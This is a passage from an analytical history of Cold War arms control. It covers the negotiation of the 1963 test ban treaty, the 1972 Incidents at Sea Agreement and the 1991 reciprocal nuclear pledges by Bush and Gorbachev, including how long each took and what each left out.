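Khrushchev received Harriman and Lord Hailsham, a British cabinet minister, in the Kremlin on the afternoon of 15 July. He began by withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three inspections, Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* (1963). When Harriman assured him that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. The Western envoys stated for the record that they preferred a full ban, but they agreed to discuss the smaller one and did not mention a number of inspections. That afternoon the three governments set aside the main subject of the previous five years.

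The remaining disputes were smaller, and the negotiators handled most of them the same way, by leaving the disputed matter out of the treaty. The first was over France, which the Soviet draft named as a party although no French delegate was present and President Charles de Gaulle was unlikely to sign. Khrushchev agreed the same afternoon to drop the reference, but kept the right to reconsider if French tests continued.

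Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, led the Soviet side in the talks from 16 July. He worked mainly from the Western draft of August 1962 and accepted much of it, according to Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* (1963). The parts he accepted included a ban on any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, a promise not to help other states carry out prohibited tests, and a veto over amendments for each of the three original parties. He objected to the provisions on peaceful explosions and on withdrawal.

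**Peaceful explosions.** The Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use nuclear explosives for large engineering works, such as a second Panama canal. The Western draft allowed such explosions if all three original parties consented. Gromyko opposed this exception, even though Moscow could veto any explosion, because he thought it would make the treaty look weaker to the public. Verification was also a problem, because outsiders could not easily tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test.

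The Americans wanted a withdrawal clause so that they could leave the treaty if China began testing. Harriman told Gromyko that without one the Senate would attach its own reservations, which Moscow might like even less. Gromyko answered that any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway and that there was no need to say so.

Washington had already approved Harriman's idea of giving up the article on peaceful explosions to get a withdrawal clause. According to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Gromyko seemed ready to make the exchange by the evening of 17 July. The next day he produced a withdrawal clause that referred to "extraordinary circumstances", on the understanding that the article would be dropped.

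Washington found this wording too loose and insisted that the withdrawal clause mention nuclear explosions. On 19 July Harriman hinted that the talks might break down over the point, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* (1963). Gromyko replied that the American wording pointed a finger at possible violators, and that everyone would understand broader language to cover explosions too. The final text lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty," have put its supreme interests at risk. Because that subject matter was nuclear explosions, the clause gave the Americans the link they wanted without the explicit mention Gromyko opposed.

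The Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact was the most serious threat to a quick agreement, because it would have brought back the disputes over Germany. Gromyko raised it day after day, and on 18 July he asked for the pact and the test ban treaty to be signed at the same time. Harriman and Hailsham said that they could not negotiate for the rest of NATO. They also suggested that any pact should guarantee Western access to West Berlin. Gromyko said that this condition would bury the pact.

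Gromyko gave way in a private meeting on 23 July. Harriman's *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* (1963) records his statement that Moscow would no longer make signing the test ban depend on signing a non-aggression pact, since the Western governments had promised to consult their allies about the pact. The closing communiqué mentioned the pact in only one paragraph. Kennedy thought the Soviets wanted the test ban too much to break off the talks, so he told Harriman to insist on wording that committed nobody to a pact, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* (1963). The Soviets did not break off the talks, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact never concluded a non-aggression pact.

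The last dispute, over accession, arose on 25 July, the day the envoys had expected to finish. The treaty was to be open to every state, but the governments disagreed about which regimes were states. Moscow did not recognise Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan, and Washington did not recognise East Germany or the People's Republic of China. Harriman had sent Gromyko a letter proposing a procedure for such cases, and Gromyko's reply had rejected Chiang's government outright. Harriman feared how Chiang's supporters in the Senate would react, and both men took their letters back.

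Harriman's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* (1963) shows that the three negotiators settled the matter orally. All three original parties would keep the official records of the treaty, and a regime could submit its ratification to any of them that recognised it. The others could refuse the ratification but would not challenge the government that accepted it. Hailsham complained that the Americans had not consulted him about the letter, and he expected another day's delay. But an American delegate telephoned the White House with the formula, and the negotiators initialled the treaty the same day.

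After negotiators dropped the article on peaceful explosions, Article I banned nuclear test explosions and "any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. Officials in Washington now feared that the treaty's opponents would say it prohibited the use of nuclear weapons in war. Kennedy decided that raising the point with the Soviet side would be enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* of 24 July 1963. When Harriman raised it the next day, Gromyko looked baffled and said that the treaty was about tests.

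The Moscow talks are usually said to have taken ten days, or twelve counting from the envoys' arrival, and ADST counts 21 days to the signing ceremony on 5 August. All three figures leave out most of the work. The West had proposed its draft almost eleven months before the initialling, and Eisenhower had offered an atmospheric ban more than four years before it. A forecaster should probably start the proposal clock at Eisenhower's offer, because it already contained the idea that eventually succeeded. The negotiation clock ran for only ten days partly because earlier negotiators had identified what to leave out.

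### The price of Senate approval

The smaller scope helped in Washington as well as in Moscow. Senators who opposed a test ban had prepared to argue that the Soviet Union would cheat by testing underground. Rusk told Kennedy on 24 July that several of them were disappointed because many of their arguments no longer applied to the treaty.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were harder to satisfy. In April they had told McNamara, the secretary of defense, that the country needed to test "in all environments" to keep its lead in nuclear technology. Their opposition at the Senate hearings would probably have defeated the treaty. On 12 August they agreed to support it on four conditions, known as safeguards:

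- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- well-supported weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy adviser who took part in the Moscow talks, later said that the Chiefs had charged a "high price". The third safeguard alone kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff on standby until 1993, and Burr and Montford put its total cost at between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. The first safeguard had greater consequences, because it committed the administration to pursuing an activity that the treaty merely allowed.

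Some critics remained unconvinced, among them Edward Teller, a physicist who had directed one of the weapons laboratories. The administration campaigned for public support and courted Republicans. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, three days after Kennedy ratified it. That was eleven weeks after the Moscow talks ended, several times as long as the talks themselves. The treaty began working as soon as it was in force, because a government can stop testing without installing anything.

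### Cleaner air and more tests underground

The treaty did most of what its makers wanted on fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never again tested in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and together carried out a little over 70 atmospheric tests by 1980, according to Burr and Montford. That is about four a year from China's first explosion in 1964, compared with almost 40 a year for the three original parties between 1953 and 1958.

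The effect on health is harder to measure. An American government study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. UN estimates show that the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By 2000 it had fallen by about 95 percent. Not all of that decline was due to the treaty, because the superpowers had already finished their atmospheric test series at the end of 1962 and radioactive material decays. But they had stopped testing before and resumed in 1961, and a binding treaty made a second resumption much harder.

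Testing continued underground. By the usual count, the United States carried out 815 underground tests and the Soviet Union 496. More than 700 of the American tests and all but two of the Soviet ones came after 1962. Underground testing was more expensive, but it let weapons designers keep developing new warheads.

The treaty also did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a ban. He had warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect. Kennedy's advisers had known that a determined country could stay outside the treaty or develop a bomb through underground tests, and some thought a partial ban merely "worth a try".

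### Did the partial ban displace a full one?

Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty weakened public and official pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. People had marched against fallout, and once the explosions moved underground, far fewer had a personal reason to object, although the weapons were no less dangerous. The later record fits this account. The superpowers did not agree to limit the size of their underground tests until the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Governments completed a comprehensive treaty only in 1996, and the US Senate then rejected it.

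A full ban was probably impossible in 1963. Khrushchev had refused to allow even one inspection, and Goodby thought three would have been too few for the Senate. Burr and Montford add that even if the two sides had compromised on the number of inspections, other problems would probably have prevented agreement. If the Western envoys had rejected the smaller ban, the likely result would have been no treaty and more atmospheric tests.

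The reply is convincing for July 1963. The best chance of a broader agreement was probably in the spring of 1960, when the two sides disagreed on only two numbers. They failed then partly because a spy plane was shot down and the count of Soviet earthquakes was exaggerated. The partial ban did not yet exist, so it played no part. Years of intense public anger about fallout had also failed to persuade Khrushchev to admit inspectors or the Joint Chiefs to give up testing, so a few more years of it probably would not have been enough.

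The critics have a stronger case about what happened after 1963. Moscow's resistance to inspection would have blocked a full ban for a long time in any case, but the safeguards promised the American weapons laboratories continued work, which made a later ban harder for Washington to accept even if Moscow changed its mind. The treaty's limited scope did less harm than the concessions the administration made at home to secure it.

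The negotiators had tried to leave room for a later ban on underground tests. Under Article I, the ban on underground explosions that leak radioactive debris does not prejudice a future treaty banning all tests, including underground ones, and Article II allows amendments. In 1988 six countries, led by Mexico and Indonesia, proposed using Article II to extend the ban to every environment. Enough parties supported the request to force a conference, which met in January 1991, according to Atomic Archive. The United States made clear it would block any such amendment, using the veto that Gromyko had readily accepted on the second day of the Moscow talks.

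## Rules of conduct: the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how American and Soviet crews should behave when they met on or above the high seas. It did not limit the size of either navy, the weapons its ships carried or the waters they sailed in. The United States first proposed talks in March 1968, and the two delegations worked out the rules in two nine-day sessions, in October 1971 and May 1972.

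### Collisions and close passes

Early in the Cold War, the deadliest encounters were in the air. Between 1945 and 1960, "a series of mostly one-sided air duels" killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators, according to the naval historian David Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018).

American and Soviet ships began to meet more often in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Navy grew from a coastal force into a worldwide one. Smith explains in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that it started sailing to the same trouble spots as American ships. The Vietnam War also brought the two fleets closer. Ships bumped one another, aircraft flew low over decks, and crews on both sides made threatening movements. On 10 and 11 May 1967, first one Soviet destroyer and then another scraped against the American destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan.

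Much of this was deliberate. A Soviet ship that followed an American aircraft carrier could learn how the carrier operated, and an American destroyer could try to drive the Soviet ship away by steering close to it. Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, according to a review by Bogart (2018). That is about nine a year, but the count includes encounters with Soviet client states and surely misses close passes that left no record.

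Washington proposed talks two years before the serious collision of April 1970. Moscow accepted in November 1970, almost a year before another serious collision in October 1971. The first collision may have helped to persuade the Soviet government, but the dates do not quite support Smith's claim that the two collisions made it obvious that something had to be done.

Both navies had reasons to want rules. Soviet commanders feared that their young, inexperienced officers might rashly start a confrontation between the superpowers, according to a review of Winkler's work reprinted on the news site Khabarhub. Marolda (1996) recounts in *Conflict and Cooperation* that Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, told a Senate committee in March 1971 that "we would lose" a conventional war with the Soviet Navy. Zumwalt had an interest in sounding alarmed, because the committee controlled his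 budget.

### From the proposal to the summit

The two sessions were a small part of a process that lasted more than four years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1968 | The United States proposes talks |
| November 1970 | The Soviet Union accepts |
| 19 February 1971 | The White House orders a study of the American position |
| 26 May 1971 | President Richard Nixon's decision on the talks |
| October 1971 | First round, in Moscow |
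| 11 November 1971 | The White House orders a study for a second round |
| 11 February 1972 | Nixon's decision on the second round |
| May 1972 | Second round, in Washington |
| 25 May 1972 | The two sides sign the agreement in Moscow |

The dates of Nixon's decisions come from a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

Accounts differ on when the Moscow round opened. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists gives 1 October, which is probably too early. Moss, a specialist on Nixon's diplomacy writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, puts the round in the same week as the announcement that Nixon would visit Moscow. The State Department's documentary history, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (Geyer, Howland and Sieg 2006), dates that announcement to 12 October, so the talks most likely opened within a day or two of then. The Federation's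 date for the Washington round, 17 May 1972, also looks wrong as an opening day. A nine-day round starting then would have run to 25 May, when the agreement was signed in Moscow, so 17 May was more likely the last day of the round.

American officials spent much longer preparing for the talks than holding them. In the first study order for the talks, *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), the National Security Council asked the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs to estimate Soviet positions, weigh the military and intelligence risks and write a negotiating plan. They had less than three weeks, but the first session came seven months after the deadline.

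John Warner, the under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation. At the end of the Moscow round, he and his Soviet counterpart signed a provisional text that needed their governments' approval. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a set of White House papers from early November, reported that the text met all the major American objectives. It did so partly because the Soviet delegation had agreed to put off the subjects that Warner had no authority to discuss, mostly encounters between aircraft. Warner expected Moscow to withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with those subjects.

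In the second study order, *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) asked whether to complete the October text before meeting again, and whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments. The two countries chose an intergovernmental agreement. Warner, by then secretary of the navy, signed it for the United States, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed it for the Soviet Union.

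The proposal clock is therefore four years and two months, and the negotiation clock is about seven months. The force clock is zero, because the agreement took effect on the day it was signed, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. Like the Hotline memorandum, the 1972 accord was an executive agreement. The operation clock is also very short, because captains needed only orders to start following the rules.

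### What captains and pilots had to do

Most of the rules for ships restated good seamanship. Captains had to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Ships could still watch the other navy, but they had to stay far enough away not to endanger or "embarrass" (get in the way of) the vessels they were watching. Ships manoeuvring near each other had to use accepted international signals, and ships exercising with submarines had to warn nearby vessels.

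Other rules dealt with intimidation. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They also could not launch objects toward those ships or shine searchlights on their bridges, which could blind the officers steering. Pilots had to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They could not simulate attacks on them, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects nearby.

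Under the agreement, each side would also normally give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two governments would exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, and delegations would meet every year to review how the rules were working.

Suppose an American destroyer is escorting a carrier in the Mediterranean, and a Soviet destroyer is following them to observe flight operations. The carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind to launch and land aircraft. Before 1972, the Soviet captain might have cut across the carrier's path and forced it to turn while aircraft were waiting to land. The American destroyer might then have steered at the Soviet ship and aimed its guns, with each captain relying on the other to turn first.

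Under the agreement, the Soviet ship may keep following, but it must stay outside the formation and leave the carrier room to operate. It must also signal before changing course nearby. The American destroyer may stay between the two ships, but it may not ram the Soviet ship, aim weapons at it or shine lights at its bridge. If the Soviet captain cuts in anyway, the American captain avoids the collision and reports what happened. Officials in Washington take the report to the Soviet naval attaché, and if the behaviour continues, the American delegation raises it at the next annual meeting. Because others will take up the harassment, the American captain no longer has to respond to it on the spot.

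The crew that suffered a violation also witnessed it, so neither side needed inspectors or satellites to check compliance. The two crews might disagree about who had caused a near miss, but naval officers could discuss that kind of disagreement in a meeting.

### What the negotiators left out

The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to specify fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The US Navy refused and insisted that captains and pilots follow the International Rules of the Road, the general rules for avoiding collisions at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the agreement was possible only because the Soviet side accepted general rules of conduct, with a promise that the two sides could revisit the question of distances.

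A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce. An officer can measure whether a ship came within, say, 500 metres, but a "safe" distance depends on speed, weather and the size of the ships. The American objection probably had as much to do with intelligence as with seamanship. A minimum distance would have kept American ships and aircraft further from the Soviet vessels the United States wanted to watch, and Sonnenfeldt asked for a negotiating position that protected "operational and intelligence interests".

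Smith writes that the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submerged submarines, the agreement's other large omission. These were some of the most dangerous meetings at sea, since two submarines following each other underwater may not know exactly how close they are. But submarines depend on secrecy, and rules for keeping clear of each other would have been hard to follow or enforce without revealing where they were. If either side had insisted on such rules, the talks would have become an argument about the two navies' most secret operations.

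The delegates left distances and submarines out of the agreement, much as the Moscow negotiators of 1963 had left out underground tests. The agreement still covered a large share of the problem, because the collisions and low passes that had prompted the talks mostly involved surface ships and aircraft. The question of distances was still unresolved 45 years later.

### Naval officers and the approaching summit

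Smith argues that the sessions were short because naval staffs kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. Winkler's *Cold War at Sea* makes a similar case. According to its jacket text, as reproduced by Menrva Books, naval officers had a bond as seamen and could put ideology aside and speak frankly, which diplomats could not.

This explanation is plausible for the sessions themselves. Officers on both sides knew the same rules of the road and feared losing a ship to recklessness. Because the talks were not publicized, a delegate could give way on the wording of a signal without looking weak at home. In October 1971 the two delegations took about nine days to produce a text that satisfied Washington, although they had never negotiated on the subject before.

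But the naval officers did not work alone. Warner was a civilian, and the White House decided what he could discuss. Part of the success in Moscow also came from postponing discussion of encounters between aircraft, which diplomats could have done just as easily.

The rival explanation is the May 1972 summit between Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The review on Khabarhub credits the announcement of Nixon's visit with giving the talks "an urgency and legitimacy". The later schedule fits this well. In early November 1971 White House officials were still calling a second round only possible, but the delegations finished it in time for the summit. Leaders want agreements to sign at summits, and Nixon and Brezhnev had nearly a dozen at this one, most of which naval officers had no part in.

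The summit is less convincing as an explanation of the first round. The Soviet Union had agreed to talk eleven months before the announcement of Nixon's visit, and the delegations probably first met within days of the announcement. They may have known that a summit was coming, but they had no deadline yet. The strategic arms agreements signed at the same summit had the same deadline and still took two and a half years to negotiate, which suggests that a summit can set an end date for talks without making a hard subject easier.

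The two explanations therefore seem to account for different parts of the outcome. The practical subject and the delegates' expertise explain why eighteen days of talks were enough. The summit probably explains why the provisional text became a formal agreement in May 1972 instead of spending another year in committee. A forecaster who credits only the professional negotiators will expect too much from talks with no political event ahead.

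### The annual reviews

The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973, with Vice Admiral John Weinel leading the American delegation and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev leading the Soviet one. Weinel had told his delegation not to boast, posture or try to learn secrets. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* recounts that the meeting began badly because an American airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied, on an impulse he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev then ordered breakfast, and he praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of his stay.

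Eight days after the meeting opened, the two governments signed a protocol that extended the agreement to civilian shipping. Each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. They added these ships only a year after leaving them out of the 1972 agreement, whereas the parties to the test ban never managed to extend it to underground explosions.

The reviews survived a sharp decline in relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations against one ship, the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected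 that postponement would let the Soviet side claim that Washington had breached the agreement. He added that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went, but it declined the lavish outings its hosts had offered in earlier years. The Soviet officers kept reminding the Americans that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for wreckage. The United States protested using the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped, according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet.

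Captain Edward Melanson, who had served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement partly for the status of dealing directly with the US Navy. If so, Soviet officers had a reason besides safety to protect it. According to the review on Khabarhub, Winkler considers the attaché channel and the yearly meetings essential to the agreement's survival. The events of 1980 support him, because the scheduled meeting gave Hayward something to postpone and gave the Americans a regular occasion to complain in person.

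### Did the number of incidents fall?

American naval officials and Winkler agree that the agreement reduced incidents. Winkler writes that their number "dropped off substantially" in its first decade. John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that the frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". In 1983 he said that the Soviets had stopped a pattern of harassment after the Americans raised it at a review, and that the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained. Lehman was expanding the American fleet to counter the Soviet one, so he had little reason to flatter the Soviets.

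Still, neither man gave yearly figures, and the available figures cannot measure the decline. Winkler's list of about 250 encounters ends in 1972 and mixes shootings, collisions and other hostile acts over 27 years. The eight violations alleged in 1980 took place within sixteen days and involved a single ship, so comparing the two rates would not show that the seas had become more dangerous. The rules also gave officers a reason to report minor breaches that their predecessors might have let pass, so reported violations could rise even as captains became more careful.

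It is difficult to say how much of the decline was due to the agreement, because other things changed at the same time. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one of the causes Winkler gives for the earlier incidents. The Soviet fleet continued to grow, which should have produced more encounters. Individual cases are better evidence. In 1983, for example, one side complained under the agreement and the other changed its behaviour soon afterwards.

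### A safer rivalry or a different one?

Many people treat the agreement as a model confidence-building measure, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* recommended a similar one for the United States and China. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. According to the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he argues from American records of the negotiation that both governments cared less about a shared danger than about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement changed only the form of their confrontation and did not ease tension.

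The American documents support Zhang on motives. The White House asked about intelligence interests before each round, and the US Navy kept fixed distances and encounters between submarines out of the agreement. Events in the Black Sea in 1988 also support his case. Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships that were exercising what Washington regarded as their right to pass peacefully through Soviet territorial waters. The dispute had moved beyond the high seas, the only waters the agreement covered, so the two governments had to negotiate a separate understanding about passage.

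Winkler, who is closer to the subject than Zhang, gives a more favourable account. He was the staff historian of a naval foundation and spoke at the fortieth annual review, so he may be inclined to be generous. But much of his evidence concerns conduct, which is easier to observe than tension. He describes specific protests that had results, and meetings that continued while other contacts were shrinking.

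The two historians disagree less than they seem to. The negotiators set out to make encounters safer, and the agreement did not address the naval rivalry itself. Zhang is probably right that the rivalry continued in another form, but the form matters a great deal, because a ship that watches from a safe distance is much less likely to kill anyone than one that cuts across a carrier's bow. Zhang's argument is a good reason not to expect rules of conduct to improve relations in general.

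### The agreement since 2014

Close passes by Russian aircraft became a recurring problem after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In April 2016 two Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea, and some reports put the distance at five feet. Winkler called the 2016 passes "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old accord, a description that now seems to understate the problem a little.

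Russian officials responded by renewing the old Soviet request for fixed distances. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of Russia's lower house, complained in 2016 that the agreement specified none. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, suggested the following year that the two countries could update it. The US Navy still opposed fixed distances, but Moss thought it might be time to adopt them. Radar and satellite navigation had made distances easy to measure. American commanders were required to defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent", and they had to guess the intentions of a pilot approaching at more than 500 knots.

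The two navies held a review at Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, although a US law passed after the seizure of Crimea restricted military cooperation with Russia. Some earlier meetings had been several years apart. The agreement was still in force on its fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Winkler wrote then that the war could justify withdrawing from the agreement, but that its negotiators had designed it for such times, when one captain's mistake might look like an act of war. It is unclear whether the navies have resumed their annual meetings.

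## Parallel unilateral pledges: the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. Tactical (or non-strategic) weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges. No delegations met to bargain over the pledges, and neither government signed anything.

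### How the method works

With reciprocal unilateral measures, each government decides for itself what to give up, so the two governments don't have to agree on wording and the Senate has nothing to vote on. The U.S. Department of Defense describes the 1991 pledges as "politically, not legally, binding and non-verifiable" in a list of arms control agreements. Neither side promised inspections or lists of warheads, so each had to rely on its own intelligence services and on what the other chose to tell it. Either side can stop whenever it likes, whereas a party to the test ban treaty has to give three months' notice and a reason.

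The psychologist Charles Osgood had worked out a version of the method in the early 1960s. A government announces a concession small enough to be safe, invites its rival to respond, and carries out the concession whether or not the rival does. If the rival responds, the government offers something larger. Kennedy's promise in June 1963 not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained was a step of this kind. So was the halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, which showed the method's weakness.

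Bush began with large concessions. In the address, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he spoke of steps to shrink the arsenals, "some on our own, some on their own, some together". Most were steps the United States would take on its own. Susan Koch, who worked on arms control at Bush's National Security Council, writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that the plan required reciprocity only for its proposals for talks between the two governments and for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty. She has first-hand knowledge of the decision and some stake in its reputation.

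Tactical warheads suited this approach because they were hard to cover in a treaty. SALT I and START I limited missiles, launchers and bombers, most of which satellites can count. But a nuclear artillery shell is about a metre long, and the gun that fires it also fires ordinary shells. Inspectors would have had to enter a country's warhead stores and dismantling plants to check that it had destroyed such shells, and neither government had ever allowed that. Negotiating those visits could have taken years.

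### Three weeks in Washington

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained Gorbachev and tried to take power. The coup collapsed within three days. Immediately afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, began discussing how to take advantage of a Soviet Union too troubled to threaten its neighbours. They also had reason to worry about who would control the thousands of Soviet warheads if the country broke apart.

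Bush asked his advisers for new ideas on nuclear weapons at a National Security Council meeting on 5 September. Scowcroft favoured acting on tactical weapons without negotiating. Most of the weapons on his list had become a burden. With Germany reunified and Soviet troops leaving Eastern Europe, the Army's Lance missiles, which had a range of about 130 kilometres, could hit little except Germany and its newly democratic neighbours. The Navy's nuclear weapons took up space and training time and caused disputes with allies over port visits. Washington also wanted to remove its warheads from South Korea, and a worldwide withdrawal let it do so without seeming to abandon that country.

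General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already proposed scrapping nuclear artillery. He recalled in his memoirs that the Pentagon's civilian policy staff had firmly opposed the idea. He revived it after the September meeting, and Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, supported the wider package. Bush gave his address 22 days after that meeting.

A few senior people at the White House and the Pentagon did most of the work, and the committees that normally prepared American arms control positions had little part in it. Those committees existed to find objections, some of which would probably have been good. Leaving them out helped the small group meet the deadline, but it also meant that few specialists had considered what the United States might want from Moscow in return.

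Koch reports that the Soviet Union and close American allies learned of the plan only hours before the address, and only at the highest level. Selected heads of government and the NATO secretary general received letters from Bush when their offices opened on 27 September. Bush then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then still a Soviet republic. He asked for their reactions, but there was no time for detailed consultation. The allies had little reason to complain, since many Europeans had wanted the short-range weapons removed for years.

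Gorbachev therefore had almost no time to prepare an answer before Bush called. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, released transcripts of that call and of the 5 October call in which Gorbachev set out the Soviet steps, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Producing a new position on nuclear weapons in eight days was very fast for a Soviet government.

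The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. At the Malta summit in December 1989, for example, Gorbachev proposed removing tactical nuclear weapons from ships, but the Americans declined to discuss it. NATO had also offered in July 1990 to remove its nuclear artillery shells from Europe if the Soviet Union did the same, but only once talks on short-range weapons had begun.

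The proposal clock is thus 22 months for the naval weapons and 15 months for the artillery, counting to Gorbachev's matching announcement. The negotiation clock does not apply because there was no negotiation. The closest substitute is the eight days between the two announcements, but that measures how quickly Moscow could decide, so a forecaster should not average it with the length of real talks. The force clock does not apply either, because the pledges never became legally binding.

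### What each side pledged

Bush's address and Gorbachev's reply covered most of the same weapons. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Yeltsin restated the Soviet pledges for Russia and added to them.

| Weapons | Washington | Moscow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Matched |
| Nuclear land mines | Already retired | Destroy all | Moscow did as Bush asked |
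| Air defence warheads | Already retired | Store all and destroy some; half under Yeltsin | Less than Bush asked |
| Tactical weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all and destroy many | Remove all and destroy some; a third under Yeltsin | Matched, but Washington ignored a Soviet offer to destroy them all |
| Bombs for tactical aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Store all if Washington did; destroy half under Yeltsin | Washington did not take up the storage offer |
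| Strategic bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert | Matched |
| Land-based strategic missiles | Take 450 off alert | Take 503 off alert | Exceeded |
| Nuclear tests | No pledge | Stop for one year | Ignored at first |

The two sides gave up very little in some of these concessions. The 450 American missiles were old Minuteman IIs that the United States was already due to retire under START I, which Bush and Gorbachev had signed eight weeks before the address. Soviet bombers did not normally stand on nuclear alert, so taking them off it changed almost nothing. Taking American bombers off alert was a real change, because they had been on some form of it since the 1950s.

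Bush also cancelled plans for several weapons still in development, including mobile intercontinental missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. The United States would make these moves whatever Moscow did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). Gorbachev cancelled a similar Soviet missile for bombers and stopped work on a small mobile missile. He kept the mobile missiles he already had, but promised to confine the ones carried on trains to their bases.

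The two governments disagreed mainly about aircraft bombs. NATO regarded American bombs in Europe as proof of the American commitment to defend it, and Bush said he would keep them. In October 1991 NATO ministers decided to cut the number of bombs by about half, a partial response to the Soviet offer. The rest stayed at air bases in several allied countries, and Russian diplomats have complained about them ever since.

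The American response on testing came a year later, when Congress halted US tests in the autumn of 1992. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

The pledges barely affected the most powerful weapons. Bush's plan left Trident submarines alone, and the *Los Angeles Times* noted that the missiles on one of them could destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities within half an hour of launch. Gorbachev did offer to cut Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, below the START I limit of 6,000, and he proposed new talks to halve what remained.

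### The second round

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992, Bush announced that the United States would stop building the B-2 bomber after 20 aircraft instead of the planned 75. He also ended production of the newest submarine warhead and the large Peacekeeper missile, and cancelled the small intercontinental missile. The next day, Yeltsin announced that, besides the cuts in tactical weapons, Russia would stop building two types of heavy bomber and that about 600 strategic missiles were off alert. His staff must have prepared most of this before hearing Bush, so in the second round the two governments were mainly cutting programmes they could no longer justify or afford, rather than responding to each other.

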